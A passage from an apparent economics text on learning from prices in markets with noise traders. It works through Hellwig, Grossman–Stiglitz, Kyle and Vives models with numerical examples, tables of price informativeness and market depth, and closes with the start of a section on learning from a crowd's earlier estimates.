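The next step is to match this expression with the guess. The signal s appears in it once, with the coefficient τε/ρ, so

a = τε/ρ

Replacing ẑ by (c·p − k)/a and collecting the terms in p and the constants gives the other two unknowns, c = T/(ρ + aτu) and k = τθ·θ̄/(ρ + aτu). Each unknown has only one solution, so there is only one equilibrium of this linear form.

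The demand is easier to interpret in a rearranged version:

x = a(s − p) − b(p − θ̄), with b = τθ/(ρ + aτu)

The trader buys when her signal is above the price. She also leans against the market, selling a little when the price is above the prior mean and buying a little when it is below. Putting the demands back into the market-clearing condition gives the price:

p = θ̄ + λ[a(θ − θ̄) + u], with λ = (ρ + aτu)/T

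### A worked example

Let ρ = 2, τθ = 1, τε = 4 and τu = 1. Then a = 2, and the price signal ẑ has precision 2² × 1 = 4, the same as a private signal. The total precision is 9, so the weights on the prior mean, the trader's own signal and ẑ are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. These parameters also give b = 1/4 and λ = 4/9.

Traders see the price and have to work back to ẑ. With these numbers, the price moves by λa = 8/9 for every unit that ẑ moves, so ẑ is 9/8 times as far from the prior mean as the price is. In terms of the price itself, the estimate is

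E[θ | s, p] = θ̄ + (4/9)(s − θ̄) + (1/2)(p − θ̄)

In general, the coefficient on the price is aτu/(ρ + aτu).

Suppose the prior mean is 100, the price is 100.8 and a trader's signal is 101.2. Then ẑ is 100.9, and her estimate is 100 + 0.533 + 0.4 = 100.93. She expects to earn 0.133 per share, with a remaining variance of 1/9, so she buys 0.133 × 9/2 = 0.6 shares. The rearranged demand also gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6.

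A ẑ of 100.9 fits many combinations of asset value and noise trading. The asset may be worth 100.9 with no noise trading, 101 with noise traders selling 0.2 shares per trader, or 100.4 with noise traders buying one share per trader. A trader's own signal helps her judge which of these is most likely.

In this market, signals reach the price through the traders' demand schedules. The trader's schedule is 227.4 − 2.25p. If she had seen 102.2, it would have been 229.4 − 2.25p, two shares more at every price. An auctioneer can add up all the schedules and the noise orders and find the one price that clears the market without seeing anyone's signal. Grossman's model could not explain how signals reach the price, because its equilibrium schedules were the same whatever the traders knew.

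### Better private signals, less weight on one's own

Now suppose that everyone's signals become twice as precise, so τε = 8. Traders respond twice as strongly (a = 4), and the precision of the price reading rises from 4 to 16. Total precision is 25, so the weights on the prior, the private signal and the price reading become 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. Each trader gives the private signal less weight than before, 0.32 instead of 0.44, even though it is more precise.

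This happens because the price informativeness, the precision of the estimate that the price and the prior allow, is

τ = τθ + a²τu = τθ + τε²τu/ρ²

The precision of ẑ grows with the square of τε, while the precision of a trader's own signal grows only in proportion to τε. The error in ẑ is the noise traders' orders divided by a, so when everyone's signals improve and a rises, the variance of that error falls by the square of the factor by which a rises.

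The weight on one's own signal does not fall over the whole range, though. With the other numbers as in the example, it changes as follows:

| Signal precision τε | Response a | Weight on prior | Weight on own signal | Weight on ẑ | Price informativeness τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 5 |
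| 8 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 17 |

When signals are poor, the price contains little information, and better signals mainly shift weight away from the prior. The weight on a trader's own signal peaks when the price signal is as precise as the prior, at τε = ρ·√(τθ/τu), or 2 in this example. Beyond that point, better signals help each trader more through the price than directly.

The precision of ẑ is also inversely proportional to the square of risk aversion. If ρ doubles from 2 to 4, traders respond half as strongly to their signals and the precision of ẑ falls from 4 to 1, even though their signals are as precise as before. If traders differ in precision and risk aversion, each responds to her signal with her own weight τε/ρ, and a is the average of these weights. A trader with τε = 8 and ρ = 8 therefore adds only half as much to a as one with τε = 2 and ρ = 1, despite having a more precise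 signal.

### Why noise does not change the response to a signal

The formula a = τε/ρ does not contain τu. When less noise makes the price more informative, a trader's estimate relies less on her own signal, but her demand responds to it just as strongly. If the noise variance in the example falls from 1 to 1/4, the precision of ẑ rises from 4 to 16, and the weight her estimate puts on her own signal falls from 4/9 to 4/21. Her demand still rises by two shares when her signal rises by one unit.

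A signal one unit higher raises her demand by τε/ρ shares, whatever T is. It raises her estimate by τε/T, which is less when T is large. But a large T also means that she faces less risk, so she buys more shares, T/ρ, for each unit of expected profit per share. In the less noisy market, her estimate moves by 4/21 instead of 4/9, but she buys 10.5 shares per unit of expected profit instead of 4.5, so her demand rises by 2 shares in both markets.

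As a result, learning from the price does not change how much the price reveals. If traders learned nothing from the price, they would still respond to their signals by τε/ρ, and the price would be 100 + 0.8(θ − 100) + 0.4u. When they learn from it, the price is 100 + 0.889(θ − 100) + 0.444u. Learning raises both coefficients by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise is unchanged. Vives describes a feedback in which a more informative price makes traders hold back their own information. In this market, that feedback lowers the weight traders give their private signals when estimating θ, but not how strongly they trade on those signals.

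The exact offset depends on traders being able to attach a price to every quantity they order. Cespa and Vives compare such traders with ones who must order a fixed quantity before they know the price, in a market where risk-neutral dealers set the price equal to the best public estimate. An order of this kind exposes the trader to swings in the price, so she responds to her signal by only

1 / [ρ(1/τε + Var(p))]

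If everybody in the example traded like this, the response would be 0.79 instead of 2, and price informativeness would be 1.62 instead of 5. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter would make the price follow θ more closely and vary more, so traders would become more cautious and their response would fall to 0.60. The precision of the reading from the price would rise from 0.62 to 1.43, whereas with full demand schedules it would quadruple.

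The offset is also inexact when there are few traders. Brunnermeier (2015), in *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information*, shows that in Hellwig's finite market the price is always noisier, relative to the signals, than a response of τε/ρ would imply. With few traders, each trader's own signal affects the price. If her signal is higher and the price is the same, the other traders' signals or the noise orders must have been lower, so she should raise her estimate by less than she would in a large market. With the example's numbers and the same amount of noise per trader, the response is 1.70 with two traders, 1.86 with ten and 1.98 with a hundred.

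In the large market, the response a stays at 2 even as the noise disappears. The price then approaches θ, the weight on each trader's own signal approaches zero, and the limit looks like the fully revealing equilibrium of the previous section. But each trader's holding approaches a(s − θ), twice the error in her own signal. She earns almost nothing on this position and bears almost no risk, so she is willing to hold it, and together these positions keep the price close to θ. Lou and colleagues prove that the price still aggregates all information perfectly in this limit when traders belong to groups with different risk aversion and correlated signals. With correlated signals, they cannot say in general whether a good signal raises the price, because the correlations can make a signal's coefficient negative, much as the less accurate of two readings with shared errors could get a negative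 weight.

### Market depth and what the noise traders pay

A market is deep if a large order moves the price only a little. In the formula for the price, λ is the price change caused by one more share of noise buying, so depth is 1/λ. This equals c, the amount by which traders cut their demand when the price rises by one unit. In the example, depth is 2.25.

When noise traders buy, the price must rise until the informed traders are willing to sell them the shares. If the informed traders learned nothing from the price, depth would be (τθ + τε)/ρ = 2.5, and one share of noise buying would raise the price by 0.40. But they do learn from it, and attribute part of any price rise to good news. This makes them less willing to sell, so the price has to rise by 0.44. As Brunnermeier notes, supply shocks therefore move the price more than they would if nobody learned from it. Mistaking noise buying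 for good news is rational here, because traders who see only the price and their own signals cannot do better.

More noise trading makes the market deeper, because a given purchase is then less likely to reflect information that the seller lacks. In the example, depth approaches 2.5 as noise becomes very large and 2 as it becomes very small. Better signals also make this market deeper, because traders who are surer of the value are more willing to trade against a price that has moved away from it. When τε doubles to 8, one share of noise buying raises the price by only 0.24.

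Noise traders' orders are unrelated to θ, but an order u moves the price against them by λu, so they lose λu² on it. Their average loss is λ/τu, or 0.44 for every informed trader in the example, and the informed traders collectively earn this amount. Cespa and Vives find this unsatisfactory because the model does not explain why anyone would accept such losses. In another version of the market, they replace noise traders with hedgers, who each own a random amount of a related asset and trade to reduce the risk of holding it. Hedgers accept an expected loss as a kind of insurance premium, and under some conditions their demand has the same form as u. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise (2026)* argues that the need for noise traders is an artefact of CARA preferences.

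### The price and the best public estimate

In the example, a person who sees the price of 100.8 but has no signal can work out that ẑ is 100.9. Her best estimate of θ is then (1 × 100 + 4 × 100.9)/5 = 100.72, which is 0.08 below the price.

The difference is compensation for risk. Since u = a(ẑ − θ), an observer who estimates θ at 100.72 also estimates that noise traders are buying 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 shares per informed trader. The informed traders have to sell these shares short. Each has a risk aversion of 2 and faces a variance of 1/9 per share, so they sell only if they expect to earn 0.36 × 2/9 = 0.08 per share. More generally, Cespa and Vives show that the price equals the average of the traders' estimates plus ρu/T, the premium for absorbing the noise traders' orders.

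The price therefore overshoots. The best public estimate of the payoff is 100 + 0.9(p − 100), so when the price is one unit above the prior mean, the expected payoff is 0.9 above it. At a price of 100.8, an uninformed trader with the same risk aversion would sell 0.2 shares. This equals the 0.25 × 0.8 shares that the informed trader sells because the price is above the prior mean. Her 0.6 shares are the 0.8 she buys because her signal is above the price, minus the 0.2 she sells to noise traders at a premium.

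The gap closes if risk-neutral dealers compete to absorb orders. They need no premium, so they set the price at the public estimate, and the informed traders' demand shrinks to a(s − p). The same combination of news and noise would then give a price of 100.72. But traders still respond to their signals with coefficient a, so price informativeness is 5 in both markets.

### Noise from the traders' own holdings

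Diamond and Verrecchia developed a similar model independently, and they write that they learned of Hellwig's work only after finishing. Their noise comes from the random initial holdings described earlier rather than from separate noise traders, since a trader may sell some of her shares simply to reduce her risk. They treat these holdings as a stand-in for all the private reasons people have to trade, such as saving for retirement or the change in capital gains tax when an owner dies and leaves shares to an heir.

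Their solution covers any number of traders, so it applies to Anna and Ben, with the same prior, signals and risk aversion as in Grossman's market. Anna again sees 104 and Ben sees 98. Suppose each also starts with one share, where the number of shares is drawn from a distribution with mean zero and variance V = 1.

In equilibrium, Ben's net trade depends on his signal and his initial holding only through τε·s − e, where e is the number of shares he starts with. With τε = 1, this combination is 98 − 1 = 97. The price turns out to be 100, and Anna can work out the 97 from it, because she knows her own signal and holding. But she would get the same number if Ben had seen 97 and owned nothing, or seen 101 and owned four shares. As a reading of θ, 97 has an error variance of 2, one unit from his signal and one from his holding, and therefore a precision of 0.5. Her estimate is

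(0.25 × 100 + 1 × 104 + 0.5 × 97) / 1.75 = 101.43

and she wants to hold 2.5 shares. Ben does the same calculation with 103 in place of 97, gets 99.71 and sells short half a share. Their holdings add up to the two shares in the market.

When they ignored the information in the price, Anna held four shares and Ben was short two. When the price revealed everything, each held one. The noisy equilibrium lies between these cases, and so does the precision of their estimates. Diamond and Verrecchia's general formula for n traders with ρ = 1 can be written as

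τθ + τε + (n − 1)·τε²/(τε + V)

Each other trader contributes a reading whose precision is τε/(τε + V) times that of the signal she saw. For Anna and Ben, the total precision is 1.75, compared with 1.25 from the prior and one signal and 2.25 from the prior and both signals. It approaches 2.25 as V shrinks and 1.25 as V grows.

The traders' random holdings are independent here, so they average out as more traders join. With 100 traders like Anna and Ben, the total precision is 50.75 and the price reveals nearly everything, although each trader's motives are as hard to infer as before. The noise in Hellwig's market does not average out, because u has the same variance per trader however many traders there are.

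García and Urošević (2011), in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets*, call the two kinds of noise "diversifiable" and "systematic", after the terms for risks that an investor can and cannot remove by holding many assets. Which kind is realistic depends on how closely related people's reasons for trading are. They illustrate this with noise traders arranged in a circle, where traders closer together place more similar orders. If the similarity fades with distance, the noise per trader shrinks towards zero as the circle grows, but more slowly when the similarity fades slowly. If all orders move together, the noise per trader does not shrink, and the market is Hellwig's. García and Urošević cite evidence that individual investors' orders move together, but also expect much of the behaviour to be idiosyncratic. Diversifiable noise can still keep prices from revealing everything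 if signals are costly and only a small fraction of traders buy them, so their finding does not make Diamond and Verrecchia's model a special case of full revelation.

### Several assets

With one risky asset, a higher price is always good news about the payoff. Admati (1985), in *A Noisy Rational Expectations Equilibrium for Multi-Asset Securities Markets*, solved the model for many assets with correlated payoffs and found that a higher price for one asset, with other prices unchanged, can be bad news about that asset's payoff. An asset's price can also fall when its own payoff is higher, or rise when more of it is for sale.

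With several assets, the algebra is the same as before, but with matrices in place of numbers. *Giffen Goods and Market Making* (Cespa, 2003) restates it for a large market where every trader has a separate signal about each asset. The precisions τθ, τε and τu become matrices Πθ, Πε and Πu, which also contain the correlations between assets. The traders' response to their signals is A = Πε/ρ, and price informativeness is Πθ + AΠuA, the counterpart of τθ + a²τu. If nothing is correlated across assets, each market works exactly like Hellwig's.

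Cespa uses Admati's numbers for a two-asset example. The payoffs have variances of 1 and 26 and a covariance of 5, so they nearly always move together, but asset 2 moves about five times as far. The noise traders' orders have variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 3, so people who buy asset 1 for reasons unrelated to its value usually buy asset 2 as well. Traders buy one more share of an asset for each unit increase in their signal about it.

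Suppose the price of asset 1 is one unit above its mean and the price of asset 2 is at its mean. Traders can use the equilibrium price rule to work out the sum of the noise orders and the informed orders that respond to news. This sum must be above normal by about 16.7 shares for asset 1 and 7 shares for asset 2.

Good news about asset 1 can't plausibly explain 16.7 extra shares, since its payoff has a standard deviation of only 1. Noise traders must have bought most of them. Noise traders who buy that much of asset 1 usually buy about 0.6 times as much of asset 2, or 10 shares, but only 7 have appeared. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that informed traders have bad news about asset 2. Since the two payoffs move together, this is also bad news about asset 1. When the price of asset 1 rises by one, the best public estimate of asset 2's payoff therefore falls by 3.1, and that of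 asset 1's payoff falls by 0.44.

Demand can also rise with the price. In the same example, if the price of asset 2 rises by one unit and that of asset 1 does not change, the public estimate of asset 2's payoff rises by about 1.6. The asset looks like a better bargain despite its higher price, and each informed trader buys a third of a share more. This makes asset 2 a Giffen good, meaning one that people buy more of when its price rises. In consumer theory, this happens because a higher price for a staple food makes poor households poorer, so they give up better food and eat more of the staple. CARA traders' demand does not depend on their wealth, so here the effect can come only from the information in the price. In the one-asset market, a unit increase in the price always raises the public estimate by less than one unit, and demand slopes down.

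Cespa attributes the upward slope to the part of informed traders' demand that absorbs other people's orders. The part that speculates on their own signals always falls as the price rises. If risk-neutral dealers absorb those orders instead, informed traders' demand slopes down again, though the dealers' own demand may still slope up. The distinction matters outside the model because economists have linked upward-sloping demand to market crashes, where traders who take a falling price as bad news sell and deepen the fall.

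Admati also found that noise can spread between markets. Even if everyone knows how many shares of an asset exist, its price may not be fully revealing if the supply of other assets is uncertain. A trader's compensation for holding one asset depends on the risks she already bears in related assets, so an unobserved change in the supply of a related asset moves both prices. A trader who looks only at the asset with the known supply cannot tell whether its price moved because of this change or because of news. Robertson (2024), in *Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Information Flows*, extends this kind of market to continuous trading. In this model, prices jump whenever a newly informed trader arrives and the public learns a noisier version of her signal.

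## Costly signals and traders who move the price

In Hellwig's model, every trader receives a free signal, and no trader is large enough to move the price. Real investors pay for research, and a fund that buys a large block of shares raises the price it pays. Both facts limit how much private information reaches the price. If research costs money, some traders will learn from the price instead of buying a signal, and a trader who knows that her orders reveal her information will trade less on it.

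### Who pays for a signal

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, let traders choose whether to buy a signal. Anyone who pays c sees s = θ + ε, and all buyers see the same s. Everyone else sees only the price. Traders share the prior and the risk aversion ρ, and noise traders buy u shares per trader. (In the original, buyers observe one part of the payoff exactly and nobody observes the rest, but Grossman and Stiglitz note that a signal with an error gives the same results.)

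Suppose a share μ of the traders buys the signal. A buyer's demand responds to s with the coefficient a = τε/ρ, as in Hellwig's market, so the other traders can work out from the price

ẑ = s + u/(μa)

This reading of θ contains the signal's own error and some noise from the random orders, and that noise shrinks as more traders buy the signal. Buyers learn nothing new from ẑ, because it is their own signal with noise added.

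To a CARA trader, the chance to trade at price p is worth as much as a cash gift of (E[θ | I] − p)²/(2ρ·Var[θ | I]), where I is her information. A buyer does better on average because she faces less risk and can tell when the price is far from the value. Grossman and Stiglitz average over all the signals she might see and find that her advantage is the same at every price. In cash, the signal is worth

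ln(Var[θ | p] / Var[θ | s]) / (2ρ)

If some traders buy and others don't, the signal must be worth exactly what it costs. Setting this value equal to c and rearranging gives the indifference condition:

exp(ρc) × √(Var[θ | s] / Var[θ | p]) = 1

With ρ = 2 and c = 0.1, the uninformed must face exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49 times the variance that the informed face. If the ratio were higher, some of the uninformed would buy the signal, and if it were lower, some of the informed would stop buying it.

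Take τθ = 1 and τε = 4, as in Hellwig's market, and let the noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.5. Buyers have a precision of 5. If nobody buys, the price contains no information and a signal is worth 0.40, four times its cost. If 30% buy, price informativeness is 2.06 and the signal is worth 0.22. If 90% buy, price informativeness is 4.06 and the signal is worth 0.05. The share settles at about 60%, where the signal is worth its cost of 0.10.

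### Why less noise does not make the price more informative

The indifference condition fixes the price informativeness directly:

τ = (τθ + τε) × exp(−2ρc)

In the example this is 5 × 0.67 = 3.35. The formula does not include the amount of noise. If the standard deviation of the noise orders halved to 0.25 and 60% of traders still bought the signal, the price would become more informative and the signal would be worth only 0.03. Traders would stop buying the signal until the share who bought it had also halved, to 30%. The noise in ẑ is u/(μa), so halving both u and μ leaves the price as informative as before.

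| Standard deviation of noise orders | Share who buy the signal | Price informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 3.35 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 3.35 |

The first row is different because the signal is worth 0.13 there even when everybody has it. Nobody is left to start buying, so noise affects informativeness again. If the signal costs more than 0.40, nobody buys it and the price reveals nothing, so noise has no effect on informativeness.

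The price is more informative when signals are cheaper or more precise and when traders are less risk-averse. More precise signals can either raise or lower the share of traders who buy them. With noise of 0.5, that share is 48% when signal precision τε is 0.6, 72% when it is 1, 60% when it is 4 and 34% when it is 16. A more precise signal is worth more to its owner, but it also makes the price reveal more to traders who didn't buy it, and beyond some point the second effect is larger.

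Without noise, Grossman's impasse returns. Nobody will pay for a signal that the price reveals, but if nobody buys one, a signal is worth 0.40 and somebody should buy it. In the table, as the noise shrinks, the share of buyers approaches zero while the price stays equally informative. When the noise is exactly zero, there is no equilibrium.

In Grossman's own market, the fully revealing price had the further defect that the traders' demands could not produce it. Cespa and Vives point out that this defect is absent here. The buyers all see the same s and submit schedules that depend on it, so an auctioneer can find the revealing price from those schedules. The only remaining problem is that traders have no incentive to pay for s.

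Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trading dries up before the equilibrium disappears. People in their model trade because their beliefs differ, and beliefs differ little when nearly everybody is informed or nearly everybody is uninformed. If running a market has a fixed cost, the market will close while a little noise remains. They add that opening more markets weakens the incentive to buy information. Suppose traders could also buy a security that pays 1 if the share turns out to be worth more than its mean and nothing otherwise. The uninformed could then generally work out both the signal and the noise from the two prices, so nobody would pay for the signal. On this view, prices can reward research only because it is too costly to have a market for everything.

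Grossman and Stiglitz challenged the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect all available information. Its defenders had recognised that free information was sufficient for the hypothesis to hold. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it was also necessary, and described their aim as redefining the hypothesis. In their model, the price still reveals most of what informed traders know when signals are cheap or very precise.

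### An insider who knows that she moves the price

Buyers in this market take the price as given. If one of them knew θ exactly and did not mind risk, she would buy or sell without limit until the price equalled θ. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) studies how such a buyer trades when she knows that her own orders move the price.

A single risk-neutral insider knows θ. She chooses an order of x shares without knowing the price or the noise traders' order u. Market makers see only the total order, y = x + u, and take the other side. They are risk neutral and compete, so they set the price to their best estimate of θ, E[θ | y]. The standard deviations of θ and u are σθ and σu.

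We guess that the insider orders x = β(θ − θ̄) and that the price is p = θ̄ + λy, where her trading intensity β and the price impact λ are unknown.

1. The noise order is zero on average, so the insider expects a price of θ̄ + λx and a profit of (θ − θ̄ − λx)x. This is largest at x = (θ − θ̄)/(2λ), which gives β = 1/(2λ).
2. The market makers' best estimate moves with the total order by Cov(θ, y)/Var(y), which gives λ = βσθ²/(β²σθ² + σu²).
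3. Putting the first equation into the second gives β²σθ² = σu², and therefore

β = σu/σθ and λ = σθ/(2σu)

Suppose the payoff has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the noise orders have standard deviation 100. Then β = 10 and λ = 0.05. If the insider knows that the share is worth 110, she buys 100 shares, expects to pay 105 per share and expects to earn 500. If she bought 50 shares, she would expect to pay 102.50 per share but earn only 375. If she bought 200, she would raise the expected price to 110 and expect to earn nothing.

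Market makers can compute θ̄ + y/β from the total order y, which gives them a noisy signal of θ equal to θ + u/β. In the example, the error in this signal has a standard deviation of 100/10 = 10, the same as the prior. So they give the signal and the prior equal weight, and the variance of θ falls from 100 to 50. The variance halves whatever σθ and σu are, because the insider scales her orders to vary as much as the noise orders do.

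More noise trading therefore leaves the price as informative as before. The same is true in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but there the number of informed traders adjusts, whereas here a single insider adjusts the size of her orders. If σu doubles to 200, she trades twice as much, the price impact halves, and her average profit doubles from 500 to 1,000. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* concludes that inside information is more profitable in a widely held, frequently traded stock, as long as the authorities don't catch the insider. Kyle warns that the result depends on the insider being risk neutral.

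The insider's profit is also the most she would pay to learn θ, so an informed trader who moves the price can recover the cost of research. That profit comes from the noise traders, who lose the same amount on average, λσu² = 500.

Kyle proves that if the price rule is linear, the insider's best order is linear in θ, even when she can choose any order. His proof leaves open whether there is also an equilibrium in which both the price rule and her strategy are nonlinear. Bulatov, Kyle and Livdan show that there is none if her strategy is a piecewise smooth function of θ.

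When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads out her orders because a large early order would move the price against her later ones. Her information therefore enters the price gradually. In the continuous-time limit of Kyle's model, where the time between rounds shrinks to zero, market depth is constant, and by the end of trading the price reflects everything she knows.

### Several informed traders with different information

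Most extensions of Kyle's auction give all informed traders the same kind of signal, so they all use the same weights. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2018) drops this symmetry. Each trader may have several signals, some traders may know about the noise orders or other traders' errors, and market makers may have signals too. The model assumes only that the variables are jointly normal, that at least one trader knows something market makers don't, and that market makers can't observe the noise orders perfectly.

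There is always exactly one linear equilibrium. The proof expresses every trader's weights in terms of market depth alone, then shows that depth solves a quadratic equation with exactly one positive root.

In one of their examples, a trader earns less after getting more information. The payoff and the noise orders both have variance 1. Anna sees the payoff with an error of variance 1, and Ben sees it exactly. Anna trades 0.30 shares per unit of her signal and earns 0.086 on average, while Ben trades 0.90 per unit of his and earns 0.388. If Ben also observes Anna's error, he trades against it. When she is too optimistic, he sells half as many shares as her error leads her to buy. Her errors then cost her less, so she trades 0.34 shares per unit of her signal. Market makers respond by moving the price more for each share. Anna's average profit rises to 0.114, and Ben's falls to 0.372.

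Secretly learning Anna's error could not hurt Ben, since he could ignore it. He loses because the others know that he knows it and change their own weights. But within a single market, a trader who knows everything another trader knows never earns less than that trader.

Lambert and colleagues also find that if the noise orders are unrelated to the payoff and the informed traders together know θ, noise traders lose at most σθσu/2 on average, however the information is spread among the informed traders. The loss reaches this maximum, 500 in the example above, with Kyle's lone insider.

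Their main result concerns markets with several fixed types of trader, each with its own information, as the number of traders of every type grows. The price comes to reflect everything the informed traders jointly know, even though each of them trades to hide it. The price also reflects the information in the noise orders if those orders tend to be high when the payoff is high, but not if they tend to be high when the payoff is low. The result needs many traders of each type, because when only a few people know a fact, they keep concealing part of it, however many others trade on different information.

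### Demand schedules with price impact

Kyle's insider has to choose a quantity without knowing the price. Hellwig's traders submit demand schedules, but they ignore their own effect on the price even when there are few of them, which is the "schizophrenia" problem. In *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition* (Kyle 1989), traders submit demand schedules and take that effect into account.

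Suppose there are n informed traders and each of the others submits the schedule a·s − c·p + k. If Anna buys one more share, the price has to rise until the other n − 1 traders together are willing to hold one share less. It therefore rises by d = 1/[(n − 1)c]. Her best demand becomes

x = (E[θ | s, p] − p) / (ρ·Var[θ | s, p] + d)

A price-taker's demand has the same form with d = 0. Price impact works like extra risk aversion and makes Anna trade less on the same estimate.

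She also learns correctly from the price. She knows her own order x, so she can subtract its effect, d·x, from the price. The remainder depends only on the other traders' signals and the noise orders. She no longer has to believe that other people's trades move the price while hers do not.

Matching coefficients for the numbers used in Hellwig's market (ρ = 2, τθ = 1, τε = 4, and noise orders of variance 1 per trader) gives the following responses to a signal, with and without price-taking:

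| Number of traders | Response, taking the price as given | Response, allowing for impact | Informativeness, taking the price as given | Informativeness, allowing for impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.85 | 3.37 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.57 | 4.17 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 4.89 | 4.74 |
| Very many | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Traders hold back, so their orders are smaller relative to the noise and prices reveal less. With a hundred traders the difference is minor, so price-taking is a good approximation in a large market. With only two, no linear equilibrium exists, because each trader's schedule would have to allow for the other's reluctance to trade, and they would end up unwilling to trade with each other.

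The difference persists when the noise disappears. Let q be the precision of what one trader learns from the price about the others' signals. The response to a signal is then

a = [(n − 2)τε − 2q] / [(n − 1)ρ]

A trader buys more when her signal is better, so a must be positive and q must stay below (n − 2)τε/2. With ten traders, Anna can never learn more from the price than she would from four independent signals, even though the nine other traders each have one. As the noise shrinks, traders respond less to their signals, and the price never becomes fully revealing. If traders took the price as given, they would keep responding to their signals, and the price would become fully revealing as the noise vanished.

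This restraint also affects the incentive to buy signals. *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information* (Anthropelos and Robertson, 2024, revised April 2025) models a Grossman–Stiglitz market with one large insider and small uninformed traders who take prices as given. If the insider also took the price as given, a more precise signal could make her worse off, because she would trade more aggressively and reveal more of her information. For some parameters, she would gain nothing from any signal. When she accounts for her price impact, her gain always rises with the signal's precision, so she has a reason to keep refining it.

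However, an insider who allows for her price impact can end up worse off than a price-taker would be. The uninformed know that she is holding back and that the price is a noisier signal, so they respond less to price changes, and this alters her trading conditions. She ends up worse off if she is much more risk averse than they are, her signal is poor and there is little noise trading. The uninformed are better off when she allows for her impact. Anthropelos and Robertson also cite a 2025 paper by Goldstein and colleagues, which found that informed traders in a market like Kyle's gain less if they share their signals before trading.

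### Values that traders only partly share

All these markets need noise traders, who trade at a loss for reasons outside the model. Vives doesn't need them in the market described earlier, where the asset's value to each trader, such as a bank bidding for central bank loans, has one part shared by all traders and another specific to that trader.

The asset is worth θ + ηᵢ to trader i, where θ is the shared part and ηᵢ is her own part, independent of θ and zero on average. Her signal is this value plus noise, sᵢ = θ + ηᵢ + εᵢ. Traders are risk neutral, but holding x shares costs ½κx², which limits their positions much as risk aversion would. There are very many traders, and they trade among themselves with no outside supply.

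Guess that everyone submits x = a(sᵢ − p). The private parts and the errors cancel out across traders, so total demand is a(θ − p), and the market clears at p = θ. The price reveals the shared part exactly. What is left in her signal is sᵢ − p = ηᵢ + εᵢ, a noisy reading of her own part, and its weight is

w = Var(η) / [Var(η) + Var(ε)]

Her estimate of the asset's value to her is then (1 − w)p + w·sᵢ, so her demand is w(sᵢ − p)/κ, which matches the guessed form with a = w/κ.

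Suppose Var(η) = 2, Var(ε) = 1 and κ = 1, and the price is 101. A trader with a signal of 104 gives it a weight of 2/3 and the price a weight of 1/3, so she values the asset at 103 and buys two shares. A trader with a signal of 98 values it at 99 and sells two. Neither gives the prior mean any weight, because the price already reveals the shared part of the value. Other traders' signals would add no information to either valuation.

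As the values become more alike, Var(η) falls towards zero, and so do w and the amount of trade, until the equilibrium breaks down.

The same happens sooner when signals are costly. Let r be the correlation between two traders' values, let the total variance of each value be 4 with κ = 1, and let precision cost 0.5 per unit. When others buy signals, the price reveals θ, so a trader's first unit of precision informs her only about the part of her value that is specific to her. That unit is worth 8(1 − r)² at the margin, which exceeds 0.5 only if r is below 0.75. When nobody else buys, the price reveals nothing about θ and the same purchase is worth 8. So if r is 0.75 or higher, each trader wants a signal only if the others have none, which is the paradox of Grossman and Stiglitz again. If r is below 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which everyone buys some precision, such as 0.5 units each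 at r = 0.5 and about 0.17 at r = 0.7.

The price reveals θ exactly however little precision traders buy, because their errors cancel out over infinitely many traders. In a finite market it reveals only the average signal. *A Large-Market Rational Expectations Equilibrium Model* (Vives 2011), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this difference matters little when the market is large. With n traders who allow for their own effect on the price, the typical gap between the price and its large-market value shrinks at rate 1/√n, and the effect of price impact shrinks faster, at rate 1/n. A finite market may have an equilibrium even when the large market has none, because a trader who can move the price still has some reason to buy a signal.

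Vives also considers a supply that rises with the price, as in a central bank's auction. A high price discourages banks from buying, but it also suggests that funds are valuable to everyone, which makes banks want more. The more the value of funds is common to all banks, the less their demand falls when the price rises, and it can even slope upwards. He uses this to explain why banks' bid curves at the European Central Bank's auctions became steeper after August 2007. A crisis makes banks' needs more alike and good collateral more expensive to offer. Both changes make bids less sensitive to the price and lead banks to buy less precise information.

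Rahi and Zigrand (2018), in *Information Acquisition, Price Informativeness, and Welfare*, point out that in Vives's market one trader's decision to buy a signal has no effect on anyone else's, because the price reveals the average value however many people are informed. They divide traders into groups that each value the asset differently, and let a share of each group buy signals. If two groups are the same size, are equally risk averse and have signals of equal quality, the price is proportional to λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the groups' values and λ₁ and λ₂ are here the shares that buy. If the two values are also independent with equal variance, the second group's information is noise to the first. The price then resolves 80% of the variance of θ₁ when half as many people buy in the second group as in the first, and 50% when equally many buy.

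So when members of one group buy signals, the price becomes less useful to the other group, whose members then have more reason to buy signals themselves. Purchases can therefore lead to more purchases, whereas in Grossman and Stiglitz's market each purchase makes the next one less attractive. When the groups' values are negatively correlated, the same market can have one equilibrium in which nobody in a group buys a signal and another in which everybody in it does.

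## Learning from a crowd's past actions

In the markets described so far, people learn from a price that forms while they trade. They can also learn from what others did earlier. A farmer sees which crops her neighbours planted last year, and a diner sees which restaurant has filled up. Each person in this section's models wants only to judge θ correctly. Other people's actions do not affect her payoff, so she uses them only as evidence about θ.

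### The latest estimate is enough

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara estimate θ one after another, and each announces their estimate. They have no prior information about θ, and their signals are equally precise, with independent errors. Anna sees 104 and announces it. Ben sees 98 and announces the average of the two signals, (s₁ + s₂)/2 = 101. Clara sees 107.

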